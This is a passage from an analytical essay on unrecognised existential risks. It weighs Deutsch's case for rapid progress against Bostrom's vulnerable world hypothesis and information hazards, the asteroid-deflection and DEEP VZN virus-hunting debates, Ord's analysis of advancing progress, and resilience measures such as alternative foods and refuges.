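| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare | Add no funding |
| Serious preparation begins only with a large project, and a project that starts earlier takes longer | Start a large project at once |
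| Superintelligence or universal surveillance could remove the danger if it came first | Oppose extra funding |
| Open opposition would alienate scientists whose cooperation is worth more | Work with the researchers |

Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder and sees no reason to think it ends there. He suggests that people rarely encounter them in ordinary life because billions of others have already tried to live well and learned from the results. Nobody has comparable experience of steering the far future.

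A simple calculation shows how valuable it can be to find a crucial consideration early. Suppose a plan is expected to do 10 units of good, but there is a 30% chance that some undiscovered fact means it will do 10 units of harm instead. Acting at once is worth 4 units on average. Settling the question first would let us drop the plan in the bad cases and gain 7 units on average, so the answer is worth up to 3 units. If the chance of a reversal is only 5%, the answer is worth at most half a unit.

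But finding one more consideration may not settle the question. A group that changed course with each new consideration could spend years undoing its own work. Bostrom admits he has no crisp answer to this. He suggests changing one's estimates by less than each new argument seems to warrant, avoiding hasty and irrevocable acts, and investing in more analysis. He would also build up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely.

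Bostrom's provisional conclusions differ sharply from Deutsch's. In 2014 he wanted faster progress on controlling AI but slower progress in computer hardware, because faster computers would probably leave less time to prepare for AI. He found it very hard to tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad. He suggested that a secretary who set up a useful mailing list for Oxford's computer science department might be making the world worse by helping AI arrive sooner. If Bostrom is right to be this unsure about growth, a crucial consideration could reverse the case for creating as much wealth as possible.

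### When strategy should come first

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson try to determine when strategy research should take priority over other research. They wrote their essay partly to explain why Convergence, an organisation for research on existential risk strategy, should exist, so they were recommending their own line of work. They define strategy research as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. It comes between values research, which is about what goal to pursue, and tactics research, which is about how to carry out a plan. For someone who wants to reduce existential risk, a strategic question is how to divide resources among the risks, and a tactical one is how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments on AI.

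They argue that strategy should come first when a community knows roughly what it wants, is unlikely to change that goal much through further reflection, and does not yet know how to achieve it. They believe existential risk meets these conditions. For example, people in the field still disagree about how the risk is distributed among its possible causes and whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. They also point out that earlier work uncovered crucial considerations, including that synthetic biology might be an existential risk.

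They expect the value of research at each level to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the problems are vague and entangled, then speeds up as each good result raises several new questions. It slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable, and at that point they should move on to tactics. The curve is a plausible guess that nobody has tested. It also does little to help researchers tell whether slow progress means their field is young or nearly exhausted.

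A commenter called Max thought many more crucial considerations existed but doubted that researchers could reliably find them with this kind of work. Max added that the group could prove this wrong by producing valuable results within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped they would, but warned that foundational research may take time to produce results. That is a fair reply, although it makes Max's prediction harder to test.

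Rozendal and colleagues accept that strategy should not always come first. If a catastrophe is close, it may be better to act on the current best guess. Strategic insight also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, and mapping possible catastrophes may give ideas to malicious people. Rozendal and colleagues still think strategy research is less likely to do direct harm than other action, because its recommendations are general and people have time to correct mistakes in them before acting. This view fits Ord's case for early course setting, and someone who would postpone most research on particular hazards could still accept it.

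### Aiming at an unknown target

Strategic research can compare dangers that people already suspect, but it is harder to know what to study in order to find a danger nobody has thought of. If any of ten theories might turn out to be Theory X, and there is only enough money to speed up one of them, a random choice has a one in ten chance of being right.

Deutsch answers that good explanations have reach, meaning that they apply far beyond the problems they were made to solve. Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, counts this among Deutsch's boldest claims. The lecture gives the example that people can explain how quasars, billions of light years away, shoot out jets of matter at nearly the speed of light. Einstein published the theory of gravity behind that explanation about half a century before astronomers identified the first quasar. Similarly, a general theory could expose a danger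 that its inventors never considered.

Scientists may also need a theory to notice a danger at all. In another passage quoted on Goodreads, Deutsch writes that scientists cannot even obtain the crucial data until they have a theory of what to look for. If so, people might already be seeing signs of a problem without recognizing them, which weakens Hanson's advice to wait for problems to appear.

Researchers can decide where to look by finding contradictions between accepted theories, since at least one of the theories must be wrong. Deutsch told Naval that Newton's theory had gravity travelling instantaneously, and that people recognised this as a problem before Einstein solved it. Someone worried about a collider could likewise start from the apparent conflict between general relativity and quantum theory, which Barnum mentions.

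All this makes undirected research more promising, but it remains a gamble. Scientists often learn how widely a theory applies only after they have developed it, and a widely applicable theory may be just as useful to someone designing weapons. Somebody also has to think of applying it to the hazard. The decades between the first nuclear arsenals and the first fears of nuclear winter suggest that this can take a long time. It therefore seems better to concentrate on theory in fields where powerful experiments or technologies are already in development than to accelerate all of science.

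### Whether the knowledge will come in time

People can't count on even well-chosen research to produce the discovery they need before the danger arrives, because they can't predict discoveries. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose theory of knowledge underlies Deutsch's, argued that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would have discovered it already. Zender, in *The Unknowable Future*, gives the example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that physicists had discovered all of the more important fundamental laws. Quantum mechanics and relativity soon proved him wrong.

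Deutsch agrees. He says the future of civilisation is less predictable than Russian roulette, in which the player at least knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. He told Harris that nothing guarantees humanity will survive, only that it can. To explain why he is still an optimist, he tells a story about a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. During that year the king might die, or the prisoner might escape or learn a trick that makes the horse seem to talk. The prisoner can't know in advance which idea might save him, but it would be a mistake to plan as though he will never have one.

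Having many possible ways out does help. If the prisoner has twenty independent ones, each with a 5% chance of working, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. But real ways out are often not independent, because an early disaster cuts short every line of research at once.

Deutsch would object to this calculation. When the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation only a 50% chance of surviving the century, Deutsch said that probability was the wrong way to discuss survival, because it depends on whether people create the right knowledge in time. Avoiding probabilities makes it difficult to set priorities, because somebody dividing a budget between asteroids and engineered diseases needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely. Barnum criticises Deutsch's rejection of inductive reasoning, and says it would be deeply problematic if it meant that evidence could never make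 a scientific law more probable.

Deutsch's other example is the Moon programme. In 1962 President Kennedy said the rocket would need alloys that nobody had yet invented. Deutsch argues that people could reasonably expect the mission to succeed even though they could not calculate its chances. But the engineers knew the destination and could list many of the problems they had to solve, while people looking for an unrecognised risk have no such list.

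Popper's point applies equally to waiting. People who wait for a risk's conditions to arise before studying it also rely on somebody making the necessary discoveries in time, and they leave less time to make them. If discoveries are unpredictable, it makes sense to start early on research that may need many successive steps, and to keep up other defences in case the theory comes late.

### Dangers beyond human concepts

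Torres's comparison of humans with chipmunks suggests that no amount of research would reveal some dangers. Deutsch discusses a similar view, which he attributes to the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Haldane. The argument is that human senses can't detect neutrinos or quasars, so there is no obvious reason why human brains should be able to understand them. On this view, people have been lucky so far and shouldn't expect their luck to last. Haldane suspected that the universe was "queerer than we *can* suppose".

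Deutsch admitted to Naval that nobody can rule out such a limit. But he thinks that using that possibility to argue for what to do is equivalent to believing in the supernatural. People could just as well worry about a planet hurtling through the galaxy at half the speed of light, or an asteroid at 99% of it, or an illness that works on unknown principles. Without an explanation, they have no reason to prepare for one of these rather than another. He compares such worries to a prophecy that the world will end on a Tuesday, made by someone who can't explain why it shouldn't be Wednesday.

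This is a good reply to anyone who predicts a particular incomprehensible danger, but Torres claims only that such dangers may exist. Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", but he gives no argument for it there, so the remark doesn't settle the matter either.

The possibility that some catastrophic risks lie beyond human concepts makes little difference to whether theory is worth pursuing. If a tenth of all catastrophic risk were beyond them, theory could still help with the other nine-tenths. Nobody could identify that tenth in advance, because people can find out whether they can understand a danger only by trying.

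## The case that new knowledge creates new dangers

Trying to understand a danger can also make a catastrophe more likely, because some discoveries would help anyone who wanted to cause one. Bill Joy called for restraint for this reason. Bostrom has since developed the argument in much more detail, although he doubts that restraint alone would be enough.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot reliably forget how to make something.

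In Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", one fact about physics is different. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could only persuade other physicists to stop publishing by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If a government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would make the same discovery independently. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would be just as hard, at least until a few cities had been destroyed. Even if civilisation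 collapsed, survivors who relearned how to make glass and electricity would face the same danger again.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless it first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

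The number of people with such motives wouldn't have to be large. If one person in a million would use an easily made nuclear bomb, a world of 8 billion would have about 8,000 such people. Bostrom estimates that converting half of them to peaceful views would lower the risk by only perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. If the number required could lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude, halving the attackers would prevent the disaster in about 10% of cases, and across six orders of magnitude in about 5%.

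Some black balls would do damage without any such people. If a new technology let a nuclear power strike first and escape retaliation, fear alone might lead ordinary governments into war. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, billions of people could have wrecked civilisation just by burning fuel. Once the technology was in use, secrecy would do little about either danger, because the incentives behind it would be visible to everyone. Bostrom also includes pure accidents like the one in Torres's collider example, which are a reason for more theory rather than less.

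A commenter in a forum discussion of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objected that the urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable, while granting that Bostrom doesn't say it is. The objection is fair as a criticism of the metaphor. If each draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, 1,000 draws would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one black ball, and people could reduce that risk only by stopping. But in Bostrom's fuller account, a vulnerability can close when somebody develops an affordable defence, and society can also change so that it survives the dangerous technology.

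Robin Hanson doubts the trend that makes the hypothesis seem urgent. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says many people claim that small groups can do more and more damage with germs, bombs or computers, but he has yet to see anyone show this with data over time. People who claim the trend exists should be able to produce the data. But the lack of a trend would be only slightly reassuring about a black ball, because a discovery like easy nukes wouldn't show up in the data until someone used it.

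Hanson also worries that people make bad policy when they reason from extreme cases. His warning applies to Bostrom's most general remedy, which is for states to monitor everyone closely enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared. Bostrom imagines every citizen wearing a device that films and records them continuously. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he doesn't claim to have shown that the benefits outweigh them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, assumes that black balls exist but still rejects this remedy. Anyone who agrees has more reason to ask whether people could avoid drawing a black ball.

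### Harm from true information

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He lists dozens of kinds, and three matter most here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable team could act on by working out the details itself. Showing that something is possible can be enough to create a danger, since rivals then know their own efforts could succeed. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. An attacker has many options, most of them useless, so a discussion of society's worst weaknesses saves him a long search.

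Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge that attention hazards are a problem for strategic research on catastrophic risk. Bostrom accepts that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good. He responds only that one likes to believe otherwise, which is a weak argument, and he doesn't try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits in his catalogue.

Secrecy has its own problems. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s, the attempt turned a dull book into a bestseller. An adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having. Secrets also tend not to last. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the American one, with help from spies, and Bostrom reports that without them it would have succeeded within another year or two.

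A delay of a year or two could still be valuable if people used it to build a defence. Bostrom describes a related case in which a country is far ahead in military technology but can keep only about one generation of weapons secret. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. It might be safer if it slowed down, even if it didn't trust its rivals at all.

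How much harm a piece of knowledge does therefore depends on how many people could act on it and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Scientists have argued about both questions in the cases of asteroids and animal viruses.

### Turning an asteroid away or towards Earth

An asteroid more than about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill over a billion people, wherever it landed. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro (1994) put the chance of having to deal with one in the 21st century at about 1 in 5,000. They thought it reasonable to look for these objects. A proposed survey called Spaceguard would use six telescopes to find more than 95% of the kilometre-sized ones within 30 years, for $300 million. But Sagan and Ostro opposed developing the means to deflect an asteroid before anyone had found one on a collision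 course.

The most widely discussed way to deflect an asteroid was to set off a series of nuclear explosions near it. The same technique could push a harmless asteroid towards Earth. Sagan and Ostro admitted that this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. They gave the example of the asteroid 1991 OA, which could be made to hit Earth in 2070 with explosions totalling about 60 megatons. That is only slightly more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. They warned that someone might do this because madmen sometimes run countries, and cited Hitler's orders in 1945 to destroy things his own people needed to survive.

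A one in 5,000 chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact per century is about one in 500,000 per year. Even a system that stopped every asteroid would make people less safe if it added more than a one in 500,000 chance each year of an equally bad impact through misuse. Sagan and Ostro admitted that they didn't know the probability of misuse, but thought it was probably much higher than that.

Sagan and Ostro added that waiting would do almost no harm. Astronomers would probably find a threatening asteroid decades or even centuries before it struck, and by then engineers would have cheaper and safer ways to move it. This is a very strong case for waiting, because people already understand the danger and expect a long warning. The argument doesn't cover comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers would detect only a few months before impact. Comets may account for up to a quarter of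 the serious impact hazard, but Sagan and Ostro thought that a defence against them was probably unaffordable and would bring even worse risks.

Their position contains a tension, because the survey they accepted would also help someone looking for a weapon. Of the roughly 100 kilometre-sized asteroids then known, about one a century would pass close enough for anyone to turn it towards Earth. If the survey catalogued all 2,000 or so, a known asteroid would pass that close about every five years. The survey would thus create a data hazard, but astronomers can't warn anyone about an asteroid without working out its orbit.

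Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives a good defense of deflection. An asteroid would be a very poor weapon for most purposes, because it is slow, hard to hide and usable only once, and it might ruin the attacker's own country. Aiming an asteroid at a small target is also harder than protecting Earth, since engineers can push a threatening asteroid almost anywhere else. Defenders can also push an attacker's asteroid away again. Someone who only wants to kill as many people as possible could find cheaper weapons.

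This reply is convincing about governments with ordinary military aims but less so about the irrational rulers Sagan and Ostro had in mind. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, concedes that armed forces have sometimes pursued weapons of mass destruction with little military use. It also expects the threat to grow if people settle other planets. Part of the reply also depends on having the technology that Sagan and Ostro wanted to postpone, because defenders can push an asteroid back only if someone has already developed the means.

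A deflection could also go wrong by accident. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) considers moving asteroids to safer orbits before they become a threat. If the manoeuvre failed halfway, it could leave an asteroid in a "keyhole", a small region of space from which Earth's gravity would steer it into a later collision. *Mission Analysis For the Ion Beam Deflection of Fictitious Asteroid 2015PDC* (2015) traces the effects of partly deflecting an invented asteroid heading for northern India. Slowing it would move the impact point west through Pakistan, Afghanistan, Iran and Turkey until the asteroid missed Earth, while speeding it up would move the impact point east as far as the Philippines. Countries along these paths that were safe before the mission might reasonably object to it.

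In 2022, without waiting for a threatening asteroid to appear, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The crash, which needed no nuclear weapon, changed the orbit of Dimorphos. *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (2023) presents this as proof that the technique is viable. Sagan and Ostro had left such impacts out of their analysis because they expected them to be too weak or too far in the future. They were right that safer methods would come along, but this happened because other people kept working on deflection.

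### Looking for the next pandemic virus

Almost nobody can move an asteroid, so few people could do harm with a list of asteroid orbits. The dispute over animal viruses is harder because many more people might be able to misuse the results.

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for a programme called PREDICT, which searched wild animals for viruses that might infect people. HealthMap's *The PREDICT Project* dates the programme's two phases from October 2008 to September 2020. In October 2021 USAID launched a five-year, $125 million successor called DEEP VZN. According to PATH's *USAID announces new five-year project to detect unknown viruses with pandemic potential*, a statement by one of the project's partners, the teams would work in up to 12 countries and look for unknown viruses in three families, including the coronaviruses. USAID hoped that knowing about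 these viruses in advance would make the world better prepared to detect and prevent outbreaks.

Some critics feared that a field collector or laboratory worker might accidentally catch a virus that would otherwise never have reached people, and so start the pandemic the programme was supposed to prevent. Better training and containment could reduce this risk, but probably not eliminate it.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the DEEP VZN programme's plan to publish the genomes of the viruses it found. According to *The Pandemic Threat of DEEP VZN*, a set of notes on an interview with him, he regarded these genomes as blueprints for weapons and estimated that tens of thousands of people already had the skills to misuse them. Laboratory safety measures could not prevent this harm, because it would come from publishing the genomes.

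If one person in a million wanted to kill on a massive scale, a group of 30,000 people with the skills to do it would have about a 3% chance of including at least one such person. For a group of 3 million, the chance would be about 95%. These figures assume that skilled people are no more dangerous than anyone else, and the one in a million is only an illustration. But they suggest that a published result can become far more dangerous over the years without anyone adding to it, as more people learn how to use it.

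Critics also doubted the benefits. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright said that such programmes had no practical civilian benefits, according to *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against this research. A committee of the House of Representatives worried that scientists wouldn't be able to predict which of the viruses threatened people. This objection is in tension with Esvelt's, because if nobody can tell which viruses are dangerous, the list is of little use to defenders or attackers. The better the programme became at identifying dangerous viruses, the more useful its results would be to both. But an attacker might gain more, because he needs only one virus that works, while defenders have to prepare for many that may never infect anyone.

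In December 2021 two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised the head of USAID to shut down DEEP VZN. She promised a review. In July 2023 the agency told Senate staff that it was ending the programme, and the public found out in September, when BMJ Group published an investigation. USAID said its decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Matheny thought the agency had probably found that the risks outweighed the benefits.

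Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that the programme had received only about 10% of its money and had not yet been cleared for fieldwork when it was closed. It therefore produced neither useful warnings nor accidents, so its closure doesn't settle who was right. The closure does show that a government can give up research of this kind because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared, though officials in Washington could stop only the work they were paying for.

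### Speeding up protection and slowing down danger

Bostrom doesn't think people could or should stop all research. Halting invention everywhere would be almost impossible, and a world that managed it would stagnate forever, which he would count as an existential catastrophe too. He still prefers differential technological development, his 2002 proposal to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

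This could help even if somebody eventually invents everything that can be invented. Having the defence ten years before the weapon would be much better than getting it ten years after. If the defence can't come first, a shorter delay still leaves less time for a disaster.

Some choices about what to research are easy. Laser isotope separation could make it cheaper to enrich uranium, but slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for enabling more countries to build nuclear bombs. Bostrom advises scientists not to work on it. He would rather they developed better ways to monitor disease outbreaks or detect secret weapons programmes, since these help defenders much more than attackers.

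The principle requires people to have some idea which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom admits that it makes no sense if the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise. He therefore adds that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour, and that elastic bands connect some of them, so pulling one out may drag others along. People can often find such clues when the danger is a recognised one. For example, biologists warned against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, before anyone could make it.

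When a risk is unrecognised, nobody knows what to slow down. Restraint requires some theoretical understanding of the danger, so it depends partly on the theory it is supposed to limit. People could learn that a line of research is dangerous and stop there, without learning every detail, although the warning might itself be an idea hazard.

The more serious difficulty is that useful discoveries can make harmful ones easier. A better understanding of how viruses spread between species could help people design vaccines, but it could also help them choose a weapon. It may be easier to control who can act on such knowledge than to separate its helpful parts from its harmful ones. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Legitimate researchers could still get nearly everything they needed, while someone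 with bad intentions would have to get past the company's checks.

People can also separate the stages of a project. Sagan and Ostro wanted the asteroid survey now and the deflection technology later, which is possible because an asteroid gives so much warning. With viruses, it would probably be safer to watch for unusual infections in people than to collect and publish viruses that have never infected anyone. The first warning would then come only after someone was ill. Whether the added safety justifies that delay depends on how much defenders could have done with the earlier information, which the supporters of DEEP VZN never had a chance to show.

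Competition limits what all of these measures can achieve. Bostrom points out that many people are pursuing new inventions for money and fame. If one laboratory gives up a line of work that a rival would finish six months later, it delays the result by only six months. And if attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances, changing the order of inventions will not solve the problem. Bostrom sees differential development as a way to gain time, which people would then have to use for other measures.

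### Whether faster science only brings the dangers forward

If people can't tell protective knowledge from dangerous knowledge, they might still hope that speeding up all science would do more good than harm. Toby Ord examines this idea in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including technology, the economy, institutions and morals, a year ahead of where it would have been. If life generally gets better over time, every later year would be better than it would have been without the burst.

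But humanity will end at some point, and Ord shows that the value of the burst depends on what ends it. In the table's small example, quality of life starts at 10 and rises by 1 each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 60 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 65 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | none | 50 |

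If progress is sped up by a year and humanity's end has an external cause, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun, the end date stays the same. People give up a year at the present quality of life and gain one at the best quality they will ever reach. But if progress causes the end, for example through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after its invention, the end also comes sooner. People then reach the better years earlier but get no more of them, and they still lose the first year, which Ord compares to skipping a good early song on an album.

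Ord argues that historians can't settle whether progress is good overall by showing how much it has improved people's lives so far. This is a gap in Deutsch's case for rapid progress. Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad, because he doesn't try to judge which kind of ending is more likely.

But the argument gives the two possibilities different weights. In the table, the gain is 5 and the loss is 10, so the burst is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a progress-driven end is below a third. If the extra year at the end were ten times as good as the present one, the burst would be worthwhile as long as that chance was below 90%. So someone who expects a far better future would need to be quite sure that progress will end it before wanting to slow everything down.

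Ord finds the argument for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others more promising. If advancing everything by a year would do harm overall, but advancing certain parts would do good, then advancing only the remaining parts would be worse than advancing everything. Ord suggests that moral and institutional progress might be among the beneficial parts, and that it might even be right to delay science, technology and economic growth.

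### What ignorance leaves in place

In the table, people are certain to survive the year that they skip. In reality they might not, since nuclear war or a natural disaster could wipe out humanity that year. Let v be the value of the year, V the value of the whole future after it, and h the chance that humanity doesn't survive it. Living through the year is worth v + (1 − h)V, and skipping it is worth V, so skipping is better if hV is greater than v. If the future is worth a thousand years like the present one, skipping is better when the risk is more than 0.1% a year.

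This is a serious reply to people who would slow all progress, because delay keeps humanity in its present dangers for longer. It works mainly for dangers that people have already created. Ord notes that the natural risk of extinction is small. Even if every impact of the kind Sagan and Ostro feared killed everyone, an annual risk of one in 500,000 would justify skipping a year only if the future were worth more than 500,000 years like this one. The reply also assumes that institutions advance along with technology. If only science speeds up, people will face new weapons with governments that are no better at controlling them.

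Holding back knowledge can prevent dangers that research would create, but not those it would only reveal. Ending DEEP VZN, for example, left the viruses it would have looked for in the animals that carry them. If one of those viruses is going to infect people anyway, not knowing about it gives them less time to prepare. But if a virus would have stayed in a remote cave until somebody collected it or published its genome, leaving it alone was the best protection available.

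Researchers often can't tell which case they are in until they have done some of the work. They can begin in small groups and decide how widely to share a result after seeing it, much as Szilard did when he asked other physicists not to publish on chain reactions. This keeps a dangerous result from spreading immediately, but someone still has to persuade the next group to stop without revealing too much.

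## The case for general resilience

Each of the other three approaches depends on somebody recognising a danger in time. Advocates of resilience hope to avoid this. Spare food, energy and skilled people are useful in many kinds of disaster, so a society could build them up now against a danger that no one has thought of.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), distinguished two ways of making people safer. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm. Resilience means learning from harm after it occurs and recovering to a better state than before. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better.

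In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less prediction but large amounts of "generalizable resources", such as wealth, energy, knowledge, communications and the ability to organise. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Aaron Wildavsky's book, Short (1990) writes that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it. If they had only one of these kinds of knowledge, he still favoured more resilience and less anticipation, and with an unrecognised risk they have neither.

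Wildavsky had given his main reason in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written just after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. He points out that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, so proving a new activity harmless means ruling out one hypothetical harm after another, which is extremely expensive. The expense also drives out small organisations and leaves a few large ones that all respond to trouble in the same way. He thought significant accidents would become rarer, but an unexpected one would be more likely to be catastrophic because people would already have spent the resources they needed to respond.

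Suppose people can imagine a thousand dangers, each with a one in a thousand chance of occurring this century. If they build a separate defence against each, they will use one on average. A general reserve that works half as well against any of them would be a bargain at a tenth of the total cost. But an unused defence isn't necessarily a waste, any more than fire insurance is for someone whose house never burns down. A specific defence is worth buying if the probability of the danger multiplied by the harm the defence would prevent is greater than its cost. If the harm is human extinction, this could be true even for a very unlikely danger. Wildavsky partly allowed for this, since he would have guarded against the most likely or most severe dangers and relied on resilience for the rest.

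He also thought that economic growth protects people. Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, observes that between 1870 and 1970 almost every increase in industrialisation and wealth came with fewer accidents and less disease. The Econlib article cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. In his 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman accepts the general pattern but doubts that extra wealth always helps people who are already rich, noting that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. These comparisons concern ordinary accidents and illnesses, and they show little about global catastrophes, because a richer world can afford more powerful weapons as well as more hospitals.

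### Preparations that work against several causes

Wealth is the most general preparation, but people can also prepare for particular kinds of damage without knowing what will cause them. The clearest example is producing food without sunlight. A huge volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war could each put enough dust or soot into the air to ruin harvests. Whatever blocks the sun, people can still grow mushrooms on dead wood, feed natural gas to some edible bacteria, and turn plant fibre into sugar in factories.

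David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated the value of preparing such foods in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (2016). They assumed about a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cut world food production by 10%, and expected about 500 million deaths if one occurred. In their model, planning, research and development would save lives for at most $400 each. This is very cheap, but Denkenberger later founded an organisation that promotes this work, and nobody has tested these foods in a global famine. If the disaster were a tenth as likely and the preparations prevented a tenth as many deaths, the maximum cost per life saved would be $40,000. That would still be a reasonable price in a rich country, but not clearly a good one for a charity.

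Stockpiles are simpler because they need no new technology. But if basic food costs 50 cents per person per day, a year's supply for 8 billion people costs about $1.5 trillion, not counting storage, and five years' supply more than $7 trillion. Buying that much grain quickly would also raise food prices for people who are already hungry. It therefore makes sense to store enough for the first months and to prepare other ways of producing food for when the stockpile runs out.

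A refuge protects a small group, so that some people survive even if most die. It could help in a pandemic, a nuclear war or a long period of darkness. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead doubted that purpose-built refuges would add much, because submarines, bunkers and isolated communities already provide similar protection in many scenarios. A new refuge would be most valuable where these fail. In a pandemic with a long incubation period, for example, its occupants would have to be inside before anyone knew there was an outbreak.

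Monitoring gives people more time to use their other preparations. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for anything becoming more common at an accelerating rate, which doesn't require a list of dangerous viruses. If infections double every three days, noticing a disease when it has reached one person in 10,000 rather than one in 100 gains about 20 days. The extra time would greatly help a government with protective equipment in storage, but would be much less useful to one with no plan.

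The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience for AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as earlier technologies did. Because experts disagree deeply about its risks, they prefer policies that would help under many different forecasts. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few developers, which they think would create single points of failure, and would rather strengthen defences where attackers do harm. The advice is sensible for misuse that causes limited damage, such as fraudulent emails. For more serious harms, it relies heavily on their forecast, because people would have time to correct mistakes if AI spread gradually but might not if they suddenly lost control of it.

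### Dangers that nobody has named

Resilience seems most useful against unrecognised risks, yet little of the specific advice about them concerns absorbing a shock. In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong thought unknown consequences might be more dangerous than most of the risks they could name. They made four suggestions. Sensors and surveillance could detect many uncertain risks early. Proper risk assessment could reduce the danger in fields where such risks might arise. Global coordination would improve those assessments, and dedicated research would help people understand uncertain and unknown risks. In Wildavsky's terms, these are mostly forms of anticipation, and the research is a way of advancing theory.

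In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord says that people can't work on unforeseen risks directly but may still reduce them through broader efforts to create a world that takes its future seriously. Such a world would presumably be more willing to investigate warnings and give up dangerous projects. This is plausible but hard to budget for, because almost any improvement in government or education could qualify.

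Michael Dickens concludes more definitely that if unknown existential risks are a greater threat than any known risk, people should put relatively more effort into making civilisation robust and less into reducing particular dangers. Suppose one project would halve a known risk of 1%, removing half a percentage point, while another would reduce every existential risk by a twentieth. The second project is better if the total risk is above 10%. If the known risks add up to 6%, it is better only if the unknown ones add more than 4 percentage points.

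Dickens isn't sure the conclusion matters much in practice, because known risks seem easier to reduce and the world already neglects them badly. The calculation also assumes that general preparations work equally well against known and unknown dangers. They may work less well against unknown ones, since people will have designed and tested them with familiar disasters in mind.

### Precaution before the science is settled

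People might also avoid a danger without understanding it by staying away from whatever could cause it. The philosopher Rupert Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that precaution need not wait for scientific confidence when the possible harm has no clear upper limit. If the possible gain from an activity is fairly small and the possible loss is open-ended, detailed models are desirable but not essential. Read adds that an unreliable climate model may be wrong in either direction, so the warming could be much worse than it predicts. He therefore rejects the view, often held by people who distrust climate models, that their unreliability is a reason to do nothing.

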